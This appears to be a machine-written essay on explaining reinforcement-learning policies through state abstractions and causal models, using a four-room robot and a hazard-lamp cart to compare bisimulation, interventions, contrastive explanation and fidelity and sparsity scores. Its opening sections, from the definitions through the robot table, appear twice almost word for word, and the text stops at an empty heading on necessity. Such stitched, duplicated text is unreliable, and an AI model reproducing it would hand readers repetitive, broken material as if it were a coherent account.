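# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies through causal state abstractions

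## Policies, states and causal models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots, driving and medical treatment. The agent learns a policy, a rule that takes in the current state and returns an action. This rule is often a neural network that nobody can read, but a person who has to rely on the agent may want to know why it acts as it does. One way to explain its behaviour is to reduce the state to a few factors, claim that these factors cause the behaviour, and test the claim by changing them. This approach combines two ideas that developed separately: the state abstraction, from the theory of sequential decisions, and the structural causal model, from the study of cause and effect.

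### The decision process and the policy

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the probability of starting in each state. At every step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s, receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state drawn from P. The discount factor reduces the value of future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

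A state has the Markov property if it contains all the information from the past that one needs to predict the future, according to *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues. The paper calls this a strong assumption, and most real problems do not meet it. For example, a single frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Researchers call such partial information an observation instead of a state. The difference matters for explanation because an agent with a memory may act on something it saw ten frames ago, in which case no feature of the current frame will account for the action.

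The policy, written π, either maps each state to one action or gives each action a probability. To compare actions one needs the action value, or Q-value. Q^π(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

The optimal action values, Q*, are the ones that belong to the best possible policy.

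When there are only a few dozen states, an agent can store its values in a table that anyone can read. If the state space is continuous or too large for a table, a neural network approximates the values or the policy instead, which is called deep reinforcement learning. Anyone with the network's weights can compute the action for any state, but the weights are hard to interpret. Each one affects decisions in many states, and usually no single weight represents a concept such as "obstacle ahead", so reading the weights does not reveal rules such as "brake if close". The outputs are not much more help, since values of 3.1 for left and 2.9 for right show that the agent prefers left but not why.

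### When two states may count as one

A state abstraction is a map φ from the agent's states to a smaller set of classes, where states with the same φ(s) count as one. Often the map drops variables. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the example of a grouping that tracks where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, but ignores the wallpaper. The classes can also come from yes-or-no questions. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) describe the state through concepts such as whether the paddle's position is greater than zero. With k such questions, there are at most 2^k classes. A deep network also builds its own abstraction, although the features it uses have no names. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that one can treat these internal features as φ and the remaining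 layers as a function of φ.

Any map meets this definition, including one that puts every state into a single class. The condition for merging two states therefore determines what information an abstraction preserves, and three such conditions matter for explaining a policy.

Bisimulation is the strictest of them as far as the environment goes. States s and s′ may share a class only if, for every action a, they give the same reward, R(s, a) = R(s′, a), and the same probability of landing in each class C:

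Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s, a) = Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s′, a).

The sum runs over classes because the two states need not lead to the same next state, only to next states that have themselves merged. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) puts it, everything that can happen in one of two bisimilar processes can happen in the other. (Some authors use the name "model irrelevance" for the same condition. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* finds model irrelevance stricter, so it pays to check the definition in each paper.)

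A looser condition requires only that two states have equal optimal action values, Q*(s, a) = Q*(s′, a), for every action a. The states can meet it even if they lead to different sequences of rewards, as long as the expected discounted totals are equal.

The last condition depends only on the agent's policy, not on the environment. Two states may merge if π(a | s) = π(a | s′) for every action a. Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024) call this π-irrelevance in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States*. They use it to estimate how well a policy would do from data that another policy produced. For that purpose they also require the merged states to keep the Markov property, because states with equal action probabilities can still differ in what happens next.

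A made-up robot in a four-room building is enough to show how policies, states and causal models differ. Each room has a left door and a right door, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

| Room | Left door | Right door | Optimal values (left, right) | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reward 1, run ends | reward 0, run ends | 1, 0 | left |
| B | reward 1, run ends | reward 0, run ends | 1, 0 | right |
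| C | reward 0, leads to D | reward 0, run ends | 1, 0 | left |
| D | reward 2, run ends | reward 0, run ends | 2, 0 | left |

Bisimulation groups the rooms into {A, B}, {C} and {D}. Room C gives no immediate reward and leads to another room, so bisimulation separates it from A and B. Its left door still has a value of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as theirs, so grouping rooms with equal optimal values gives {A, B, C} and {D}. Grouping by the robot's own choices gives {A, C, D} and {B}.

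An optimal robot would go left everywhere, so all four rooms would fall into one class and the three groupings would nest from fine to coarse. Much of the theory describes this case, with bisimulation as the finest grouping and "same optimal action" as the coarsest. The groupings stop nesting once the policy has a flaw. Rooms A and B are identical in everything that bears on reward, but this robot treats them differently. A bisimulation puts A and B in the same class, so an explanation based on it cannot express the robot's mistake. Trained agents may well be flawed, so merging such states seems to me the wrong simplification for explaining them.

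## Policies, states and causal models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots, driving and medical treatment. The agent learns a policy, a rule that takes in the current state and returns an action. This rule is often a neural network that is hard for people to interpret, but a person who has to rely on the agent may still want to know why it acts as it does. One way to explain its behaviour is to reduce the state to a few factors, claim that these factors cause the behaviour, and test the claim by changing them. This approach combines two ideas that developed separately: the state abstraction, from the theory of sequential decisions, and the structural causal model, from the study of cause and effect.

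### The decision process and the policy

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P for the probability of each next state, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of starting in each state. At every step, the agent in state s takes an action a, receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state at random according to P. The discount factor sets how quickly rewards lose value with delay. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

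Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, say that a state has the Markov property if it contains all the information from the past needed to predict the future. They call this a strong assumption, and most real problems do not meet it. For example, a single frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. When an agent gets only partial information like this, the literature calls it an observation instead of a state. The difference matters for explanation because if an agent with a memory acts on something it saw ten frames ago, no feature of the current frame will account for the action.

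The policy, written π, either maps each state to one action or gives each action a probability. To compare actions one needs the action value, or Q-value. Q^π(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

The optimal action values, Q*, are the ones that belong to the best possible policy.

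With a few dozen states, an agent can keep its values in a table, where anyone can look them up. For large or continuous state spaces, a neural network approximates the values or the policy instead, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the action for any state. But each weight affects the decisions for many states, and usually no single weight represents anything like "obstacle ahead", so a person reading the weights finds no rule of the form "brake if close". The outputs are not much more help, since values of 3.1 for left and 2.9 for right show that the agent prefers left but not why.

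### When two states may count as one

A state abstraction is a map φ from the agent's states to a smaller set of classes, where states in the same class count as one. Often the map drops variables. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the example of an abstraction that tracks where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, but ignores the wallpaper. The classes can also come from yes-or-no questions. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes the state through concepts such as whether a paddle's position is greater than zero, and k such questions sort all states into at most 2^k classes. A deep network also builds its own abstraction, though the features it uses have no names. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that one can treat the network's internal features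 as φ and the remaining layers as a function of φ.

Any map meets this definition, including one that puts every state in a single class. The condition for merging two states determines what information an abstraction preserves, and three such conditions matter for explaining a policy.

Bisimulation is the strictest of them as far as the environment goes. States s and s′ may share a class only if, for every action a, they give the same reward, R(s, a) = R(s′, a), and the same probability of landing in each class C:

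Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s, a) = Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s′, a).

The sum runs over whole classes because the two states need not lead to the same next state. It is enough, as *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains, that the next states agree once one forgets the distinctions inside each class. (Some authors use "model irrelevance" as another name for bisimulation. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* finds model irrelevance stricter, so it pays to check the definition in each paper.)

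A looser condition requires only that the optimal action values be equal, so that Q*(s, a) = Q*(s′, a) for every action a. Two states can meet it even if they lead to different sequences of rewards, as long as the totals are equal. In practice exact equality is rare, and Raman and colleagues allow states to be merged when their values differ by at most a small ε.

The remaining condition depends only on the agent's policy. Two states may merge if the policy gives each action the same probability in both, so that π(a | s) = π(a | s′) for every action a. Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States*, call this π-irrelevance. They use it to estimate how well a policy would perform from data collected under another policy. For this they also require the merged states to keep the Markov property, because equal action probabilities give no information about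 what happens next.

A hypothetical robot in a four-room building is enough to distinguish the conditions. Each room has a left door and a right door, and γ is 0.5.

| Room | Left door | Right door | Optimal values (left, right) | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reward 1, run ends | reward 0, run ends | 1, 0 | left |
| B | reward 1, run ends | reward 0, run ends | 1, 0 | right |
| C | reward 0, leads to D | reward 0, run ends | 1, 0 | left |
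| D | reward 2, run ends | reward 0, run ends | 2, 0 | left |

Bisimulation gives the classes {A, B}, {C} and {D}. Room C gives no immediate reward and leads to another room, so it cannot be grouped with A and B. Its left door still has a value of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as in A and B, so grouping rooms by equal optimal values gives {A, B, C} and {D}. Grouping them by the robot's choices gives {A, C, D} and {B}.

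An optimal robot would go left in every room, so all four rooms would fall into one class and the groupings would nest from fine to coarse, as much of the theory presents them. The nesting breaks down when the policy has a flaw. This robot acts differently in rooms A and B, although they are identical in everything relevant to reward. A bisimulation puts A and B in the same class, so an explanation based on it cannot express this mistake.

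The choice of condition also determines which variables an explanation will mention. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, demonstrated this in a small grid world whose state has four variables: the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can press one button that advances the colour, with a penalty that grows with the current colour, and another that advances the counter, with a fixed penalty. Grouping states by their optimal action values kept X, Y and colour. Colour affects these values only because it changes the penalty for pressing a button that an optimal agent has no reason to press. Grouping by the optimal action and its value kept X and Y, and grouping by the optimal action alone kept only X.

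Walsh and colleagues report that standard planning with the shortest list, X alone, yields a suboptimal policy in the full grid, because states with different values now share a class. Explaining a policy is easier, since the policy already exists and only needs describing, but a description in terms of X alone leaves out the reward the agent could gain.

### Observing and intervening

Grouping the four rooms by the robot's choices shows that it chooses differently in B, but not why. Suppose B is the only room with green walls and the only one with a lamp. A log of the robot's runs, however long, would then support "it goes right when the walls are green" and "it goes right when there is a lamp" equally well. To decide between them, we would have to change one feature without changing the other. Structural causal models define such a change exactly.

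Deng and colleagues define a causal model by its variables of interest, background variables that supply the randomness and are generally unobservable, a probability distribution over those background variables, and one equation for each variable of interest. Each equation determines its variable's value from that variable's direct causes and its own background noise. A causal graph represents these equations with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

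The equations make it possible to distinguish the effect of forcing a variable to take a value from what observing that value tells us. *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) gives the example of predicting rain when somebody has sealed a barometer in an airtight box and forced it to show a particular pressure. In an illustration with invented numbers, air pressure is low on 30% of days, it rains on 80% of those days and 10% of the others, and the barometer is always right when left alone. The graph has an arrow from pressure to the reading and another from pressure to rain, but none from the reading to rain. Someone who sees a low reading should expect rain with probability 0.8. Someone who forces the needle to "low" on a random day learns nothing about the pressure, so the probability of rain is still 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

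This difference is written as P(rain | reading = low) = 0.8 versus P(rain | do(reading = low)) = 0.31. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the do-operator as replacing one variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows into that variable. Researchers also use a softer intervention, which shifts a variable's distribution but preserves some of its dependence on its causes.

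Whereas an intervention concerns days in general, a counterfactual concerns one particular day. Suppose that yesterday the barometer read low and it rained. Would it have rained if someone had forced the needle to "high"? *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) describes the standard three-step procedure for answering such questions, which is due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step, abduction, infers the background conditions from what happened: the pressure was low, and the other conditions were such that low pressure brought rain. The second step, action, replaces the barometer reading with "high". The third step, prediction, runs the altered model with the inferred background, and the result is that it would certainly have rained. The probability of rain is 0.31 for a random day but 1 for this day, because the prediction uses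 the evidence about this day. No one can collect data on what would have happened, so the answer is only as reliable as the model's equations.

Policies are easier to test than weather. The equation for the robot's chosen door is the policy itself, which we can run again. If we paint room B white, leave the lamp where it is, and the robot now goes left, then wall colour is a causal factor in its choice. If the policy is deterministic and the altered state includes all of its inputs, this test also settles the counterfactual for that single decision, since there is no hidden noise to infer. It is harder to determine what would have happened in the rest of the run, because the environment has its own randomness, and we need either a simulator that can replay it or a model of it.

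### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation, such as "the agent went right in room B because the walls were green", accounts for one decision, while a global explanation, such as "the agent goes left unless the walls are green", describes the whole policy. Local explanations do not by themselves establish a global one, because green walls may determine the agent's action in room B but have no effect in a room with a different layout.

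Explanations also differ in when they are produced. In the intrinsic approach, training produces a readable policy, such as a decision tree or a short set of rules. Post-hoc methods explain an agent after it has been trained, for instance by fitting a readable surrogate that imitates its actions. Among methods that aim at a readable policy, Saulières lists 54 works that learn one directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque one. Raman and colleagues take the intrinsic approach. Their agent first computes its concepts and then chooses its action from them alone, so a user can trace a bad decision to a wrong concept and correct it.

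A built-in explanation cannot misdescribe the policy, because it is the policy. However, requiring a readable form may reduce the agent's reward, and the method cannot explain an agent that is already trained and deployed. A surrogate can be fitted to almost any agent, but it may misdescribe how the agent chooses. For example, it may match the robot's choice in every logged room but rely on the lamp when the robot relied on the paint.

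The most familiar after-the-fact explanation for agents that act on images is the saliency map, which marks the input regions to which the network's output is most sensitive. This explanation is local, since the map is computed separately for each frame, and experiments are needed to test whether the marked regions cause the action.

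## Deciding what the explanation must answer

A user who asks why an agent acted as it did may be asking any of several questions, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another. For example, suppose a cart drives down a corridor where a hazard, such as a spill, lies ahead in one run in five. Its camera shows both the floor and a warning lamp on the wall. The cart loses 1 point for turning into a side aisle, 10 points for driving into the hazard, and none for driving straight through a clear corridor. In training, a sensor lights the lamp exactly when there is a hazard. The trained policy turns if and only if the lamp is lit.

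A log of 1,000 training runs would contain about 200 with a hazard, a lit lamp and a turn, and about 800 with none of these. The hazard and the lamp predict the action equally well, so the log cannot be used to separate their effects, as with wall colour and the lamp in the robot's log. A tester who controls the lamp can produce the two missing combinations, a hazard with the lamp off and a lit lamp with no hazard.

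| Hazard | Lamp | Where the case comes from | Cart's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | off | training | straight | 0 |
| present | lit | training | turn | −1 |
| present | off | tester switches the lamp off | straight | −10 |
| absent | lit | tester switches the lamp on | turn | −1 |

Switching the lamp changes the action whether or not there is a hazard, and adding or removing the hazard doesn't change the action if the lamp is held fixed. But if a tester puts a hazard in the corridor and leaves the sensor connected, the cart turns, because the hazard lights the lamp. In symbols, P(turn | do(hazard)) = 1, but P(turn | do(hazard), do(lamp off)) = 0.

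The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a similar case. Samantha cannot read because she lives in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. In that society, changing the genes behind her skin colour would change whether she can read. The hazard affects the cart's action in the same indirect way, and only while the sensor works.

### Five questions about one agent

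"Why did the cart turn?" is about one action in one state. Answering it requires the policy and some altered versions of that state.

"Why didn't it go straight?" is ambiguous. It may mean "what would have made it go straight?", which again can be answered from the policy alone, or "what would have happened if it had?", which also depends on the environment. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, are right only about the second meaning when they say that the policy alone is not enough for "why not" questions, because these concern possible worlds that did not happen.

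"What does the cart do in general?" covers every state the cart may meet, so the evidence has to include combinations of state features that never occurred in training. "Why did this run fail?" is about an outcome that the policy and the environment produced together. If the bulb burned out and the cart hit a spill, the answer has to mention both the bulb and the cart's reliance on it, and one would check it by replaying the run with a working bulb. Tests on the finished cart cannot answer "Why did training produce this policy?", because the outcome to explain is the policy itself, and answering that requires training carts under other conditions.

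Researchers have studied some of these questions more than others. Saulières sorts the literature by whether a method explains a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. This scheme has no separate category for training, although an earlier one by Milani, Topin and colleagues does. Saulières also notes that counterfactual explanations, which find the change to the input that would change the action, are under-represented in reinforcement learning. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that the field often ignored psychology and philosophy, where people have debated for decades what counts as an explanation.

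### Explanation as a guide to control

Deriving an event from a general law and the starting conditions does not always explain it, although one older view holds that it does. The philosopher Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, repeats a well-known counterexample. All men who take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr Jones takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The derivation is valid, but the pills are irrelevant. "The cart turns whenever there is a hazard" supports the same kind of derivation in every training run.

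Woodward proposes instead that an explanation must describe a relationship that one could in principle use for manipulation and control, and must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The gas law explains a gas's pressure because it also gives the pressure at other temperatures. The relationship only has to hold under some range of interventions, so "it turns when the lamp is lit" could still explain the cart's behaviour even if it failed in strong glare.

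Woodward's conditions on an intervention are strict. Applied to the cart, they require that:

- the intervention, and nothing else, changes the lamp;
- the claim under test predicts a different action after the change;
- the intervention affects the action only through the lamp;
- the intervention is not correlated with other causes of the action.

A tester who lights the lamp by spilling oil, or who walks into view to reach the switch, breaks the third condition, because the cart might be reacting to the oil or the tester. Flipping a coin to decide whether to light the lamp, and working the switch remotely, would meet all four conditions.

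An intervention doesn't have to involve a human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an earlier theory, by Menzies and Price, that gave free action a central role, but Woodward requires only a process with the right causal properties. A bulb that burns out at random would count as an intervention, so the logs of a deployed agent are worth searching for such accidents.

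Critics call the account circular because "intervention" is itself a causal notion. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to anything non-causal, but replies that the account is not viciously circular. Testing whether the lamp affects the action requires knowledge of other causal relationships, such as the one between switch and lamp, but not of the one being tested. The worry seems minor for software agents, since the tester constructs the input.

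The choice of variables is a harder problem. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that the basic interventionist account can show that high-level variables are causally relevant, but apparently not that they ever explain better than fine-grained ones. By this account, "the lamp is lit" is causally relevant, and so is a list of the brightness of every pixel in the lamp. We can check a proposed factor by intervening on it, but we need some other reason, such as a demand for simplicity, to prefer one lamp to 400 pixels.

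Woodward also limits the account to repeatable patterns and sets aside single events with more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the cart also turned whenever its battery was low, and on Tuesday the battery was low and the lamp was lit. The cart would still have turned if the lamp had been switched off, but it seems wrong to say the lamp had no part in the turn.

### Explanation as missing information

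In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl handle such cases by defining actual cause so that the test can reset other variables, within limits. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match, and either match alone would have burned down the forest. Each match counts as a cause because the fire depends on it when the other match is removed. Likewise, the lamp was a cause of Tuesday's turn because it would have decided the action if the battery had been full.

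They then define an explanation relative to what the asker knows. Let K be the set of circumstances that the asker considers possible. X = x explains an event relative to K if:

- the event happens in every circumstance in K;
- wherever X = x holds in K, it is a sufficient cause of the event (an actual cause, possibly with irrelevant extras);
- no smaller part of X = x would do;
- X = x holds in some circumstances in K and fails in others, so that the asker learns something.

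Someone who knows the cart's rule and sees the cart turn can work out that the lamp was lit, so by this definition nothing is left to explain. For someone who doesn't know the rule, Halpern and Pearl let the explanation include a piece of the causal model, such as "this cart turns if and only if the lamp is lit, and the lamp was lit". An engineer who knows the rule and a passer-by who doesn't should therefore get different answers, which seems right.

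The definition also allows degrees of explanation. If Victoria is tanned after a trip to the Canary Islands, and the probability that it was sunny there is 0.9, the trip is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9. Halpern and Pearl give a falling barometer zero explanatory power for rain because it is correlated with rain but does not cause it.

Whether the hazard explains the turn depends on the model one supplies. The hazard is a cause of the turn if the model includes the sensor, but not if the model treats the hazard and the lamp as separate inputs to the policy. The definition does not specify which model to use.

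A related weakness, Halpern and Pearl point out, is that someone can explain an unexplained event by adding a variable for its unknown cause, much as doctors name a cluster of symptoms and then cite the name as the explanation. A factor labelled "caution" in a state abstraction could have the same problem. It explains little unless someone can set it independently and see the action change.

### Why this rather than that

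*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed over 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The event is the "fact" and the expected alternative is the "foil". "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but a bad answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would account for either. Likewise, the lit lamp explains why the cart turned rather than going straight, but not why it turned left rather than right.

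The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for answering such questions is to cite a cause of the fact that has no corresponding event in the history of the foil not occurring. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) builds this rule into Halpern and Pearl's framework. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates the resulting contrastive cause as a pair of values for the same variables. For the cart, the pair would be "lamp lit" and "lamp off".

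Miller also distinguishes "rather than" questions, where the foil is hypothetical, from "but" questions, which compare two real events, such as "why did it turn today but go straight yesterday?" A log records both days, but it cannot show whether the hazard or the lamp caused the turn if both were present today and absent yesterday.

The contrastive view has practical support. Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which "why not" questions were common, and a contrastive answer is usually shorter than a full list of causes. The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?". Lipton replies that explaining "P and not Q" would require a complete account of both parts, while the asker wants only the difference.

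I find Van Bouwel and Weber's objection more persuasive. They argue that some questions have no hidden foil, because people who are curious about how a fact fits into the world may want the whole causal chain. Similarly, an inspector deciding whether to certify the cart needs to know everything its action depends on. Miller's model also assumes that the explainer already knows the causal graph, so the explainer can use a contrast to select among known causes but not to discover them.

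### Goals and mechanisms

Many people would say that the cart turned in order to avoid the hazard. Miller reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two senses of "why". People ask "how come?" to learn about a process, such as the physics that makes planets round, and "what for?" to learn a reason, as with ball bearings, which are round because people design them that way.

Explanations that cite an agent's goal are short, and people expect them. According to de Graaf and Malle, whom Miller cites, people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and want explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. But attributing a goal to an agent also implies predictions about what it will do. A cart that aimed to avoid hazards would turn at a visible spill even with the lamp off, and this one drives into it. Saying that the cart has the goal but "believes" only the lamp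 can fit almost any behaviour, unless somebody states in advance what would count against it. It is safer to conclude that avoiding hazards was the designers' goal, which they expressed through the 10-point penalty.

A mechanistic explanation would trace how the lamp's pixels change the activity inside the network and raise the score for turning. It can uncover things that ordinary tests of behaviour miss, such as a second route from hazard to action that operates only in the dark. Researchers can test the explanation by intervening on the network's internal values. But Miller argues that showing people a causal chain does not amount to explaining, since most lay users could not interpret it. A complete description of the network's mechanism would also leave out why turning was worth a point.

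### Causes in the environment, the policy and training

Specifying which system the causal model describes resolves much of the disagreement about the cart. In a model of the environment, the hazard lights the lamp, and the hazard and the action together determine the reward. The hazard is therefore the reason that turning is rewarded. Madumal and colleagues base their explanations on this kind of model, which encodes how actions influence the environment. For the cart, their explanation would presumably be that turning prevents a collision. That is true, but it is what Miller calls a justification, which explains why a decision is good but not necessarily how the agent reached it.

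A model of the policy has the hazard and the lamp, as the camera shows them, as inputs and the action as its output. Only the lamp has an arrow to the action. A user who wants to know what the cart will do when a bulb fails needs this model, and the environment model would mislead them.

In a model of training, the variables include the reward, the mix of training runs and the network's starting weights, and the outcome is a policy. Turning at the lamp and turning at the hazard each lose an average of 0.2 points per run in training, because the lamp and the hazard always coincide. The reward therefore favored neither policy. If the designers retrain the cart with a lamp that lights at random in half the runs, following the hazard still loses 0.2 points per run, but following the lamp loses 1.5, made up of 0.5 for the turns and 0.1 × 10 for the hazards it misses. If the retrained cart follows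 the hazard, the correlation between hazard and lamp was a cause of the original policy.

The correlation explains why the cart learned to follow the lamp in the original training but not in the new one. It does not explain why the original training produced a cart that follows the lamp rather than the hazard, since both behaviors fit the correlation equally well. The network may detect a bright lamp more easily than a spill, which the designers could test by dimming the lamp and retraining. Or the result may have depended on the starting weights, in which case several carts trained from different weights would not all follow the lamp.

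The table matches each question with the cart's answer and the kind of method that could produce it.

| Question | Answer for the cart | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | The lamp was lit. | Changing one input at a time and rerunning the policy; masks or saliency maps can suggest which inputs to change |
| Why not that action, as a matter of choice? | It would have gone straight if the lamp had been off. | Searching for the smallest change to the state that changes the action |
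| Why not that action, given its consequences? | Going straight would have meant hitting the hazard. | A causal model of the environment, such as an action influence model, or a simulator |
| What does the policy do in general? | It turns if and only if the lamp is lit. | A state abstraction or readable surrogate, checked on states outside the training mix |
| Why did the episode fail? | The bulb burned out and the cart relied on it. | Replaying the episode with single steps or conditions changed; causal reduction of episodes |
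| Why did training produce this policy? | Hazard and lamp always coincided, so the reward could not separate them. | Retraining with different data, rewards or starting weights |

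## Setting the tests an explanation must pass

Two general explanations of the cart's behavior fit its training log: it turns away from hazards, or it turns when the warning lamp is lit. To choose between them, we need tests that score explanations. Researchers have proposed many such tests, but each lets some bad explanation pass.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation yields the same action as the agent. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compute it by counting. If a* is the agent's action given the full state and â* its action given only the factors in the explanation, then

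fidelity = #(a* = â*) / #(a*).

If the explanation is a rule, the rule's prediction takes the place of â*.

The explanation "it turns away from hazards" matches the cart's behavior in every training run, so its fidelity there is 100%. Now suppose a tester decides whether there is a hazard and whether the lamp is lit by separate fair coin flips. In about half the trials, there will be a hazard with the lamp off or a lit lamp with no hazard. The hazard explanation is wrong in those trials, so its fidelity drops to about 50%. The explanation "it turns when the lamp is lit" has 100% fidelity in both settings.

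A fidelity score therefore means little unless we know which cases it was computed on. The test with two independent coins is demanding, but a milder one can hide the same fault. If the bulb fails in one hazard run out of a hundred, the hazard rule still scores 99.8% on the deployment log, and the 0.2% of runs it mispredicts are the collisions. An uneven mix of actions also inflates the score. The rule "It always goes straight" scores 80% in training because four runs in five have no hazard.

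High fidelity is also no evidence that the agent behaves well or that the explanation will look sensible. In the cart example, the more faithful explanation is less reassuring. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to stop models relying on planted shortcuts, and found that fidelity could not be inferred from how plausible the explanations looked or how robust the model was. One method could make a model more robust to a shift in the shortcut while lowering the fidelity score of its explanations.

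### Sufficiency, sparsity and trivial explanations

Factors φ(s) are sufficient for the action if φ(s) = φ(s′) implies π(a | s) = π(a | s′) for every action a, which is the π-irrelevance condition again. Sufficiency does not depend on the rule that an explanation uses to link the factors to actions. For example, "It goes straight when the lamp is lit" uses a sufficient factor, whether the lamp is lit, even though its rule predicts the wrong action.

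*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a graded version by Dasgupta and colleagues. For a given case, it measures the share of other cases with the same explanation that also have the same output. When the coins are independent, only half of the cases with a hazard end in a turn, so "there was a hazard" scores 50%. "The lamp was lit" scores 100%.

One can also ask whether the factors are sufficient for the reward. Lu and colleagues split the reward into parts r^i and require the factors ᾱ^i tied to each part to predict it as well as the full state s does:

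E log p̂(r^i | ᾱ^i) = E log p(r^i | s).

Lu and colleagues note that sufficiency for the reward and sufficiency for the decision are highly correlated but not equivalent. They differ for the cart, because its action depends only on the lamp, while its reward, given the action, depends only on the hazard. A method that searched varied data for factors sufficient for the reward would pick the hazard and so misdescribe the policy.

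The whole state is always sufficient. Lu and colleagues point out that a mask with every weight set to 1 reaches 100% fidelity because it removes nothing, so they also score sparsity as |ᾱ^i| / |s|, the share of the state that the explanation keeps, where lower is better. This score depends on how one encodes the state. The lamp is half of a state with two variables, but under 6% of an 84 by 84 picture if it covers 400 pixels. A spill that covers twice as many pixels would score twice as badly, for reasons unrelated to the policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, also warns that a stronger sparsity penalty may make features look cleaner while losing information that a faithful explanation needs.

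Minimality replaces the size score with a yes-or-no condition. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, define a cause as a set γ of conditions on the state variables such that

- ∅ ≠ ⟦γ⟧ ∩ Valid ⊆ Effect, meaning that some possible state satisfies γ and every possible state that does so shows the effect;
- ⟦δ⟧ ∩ Valid ⊄ Effect for every δ ⊂ γ, meaning that no smaller part of γ would be enough.

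Suppose the effect is a turn. If the only valid states are the two combinations of hazard and lamp that occur in training, "hazard present" and "lamp lit" both meet the definition. If all four combinations are valid, only "lamp lit" does. Minimality removes unnecessary detail, but it does not distinguish between factors that always occur together.

Sparsity does not rule out a second trivial explanation, which has one class for the states in which the cart turns and another for all other states. States in the same class always share an action, so the grouping is perfectly sufficient. It is also as small as possible, because an agent that uses two actions needs at least two classes. But it explains nothing, because each class is defined by the action it is supposed to explain.

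| Explanation | Fidelity in training | Fidelity with independent coins | State variables used |
|---|---|---|---|
| It turns away from hazards | 100% | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| It turns when the lamp is lit | 100% | 100% | 1 of 2 |
| It always goes straight | 80% | 50% | none |
| The full list of hazard and lamp combinations, with the action for each | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 |
| It turns in turning states | 100% | 100% | none named, two classes |

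"Turning states" and "states with a lit lamp" are the same set of states, so any score computed from the grouping alone will be the same for both explanations. The lamp explanation differs in that we can recognise a lit lamp in a picture without running the policy, and we can light the lamp without first searching for inputs that make the cart turn. An abstraction's fidelity counts for little unless we can both describe the class and set it independently of the action.

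### Necessity and redundant causes

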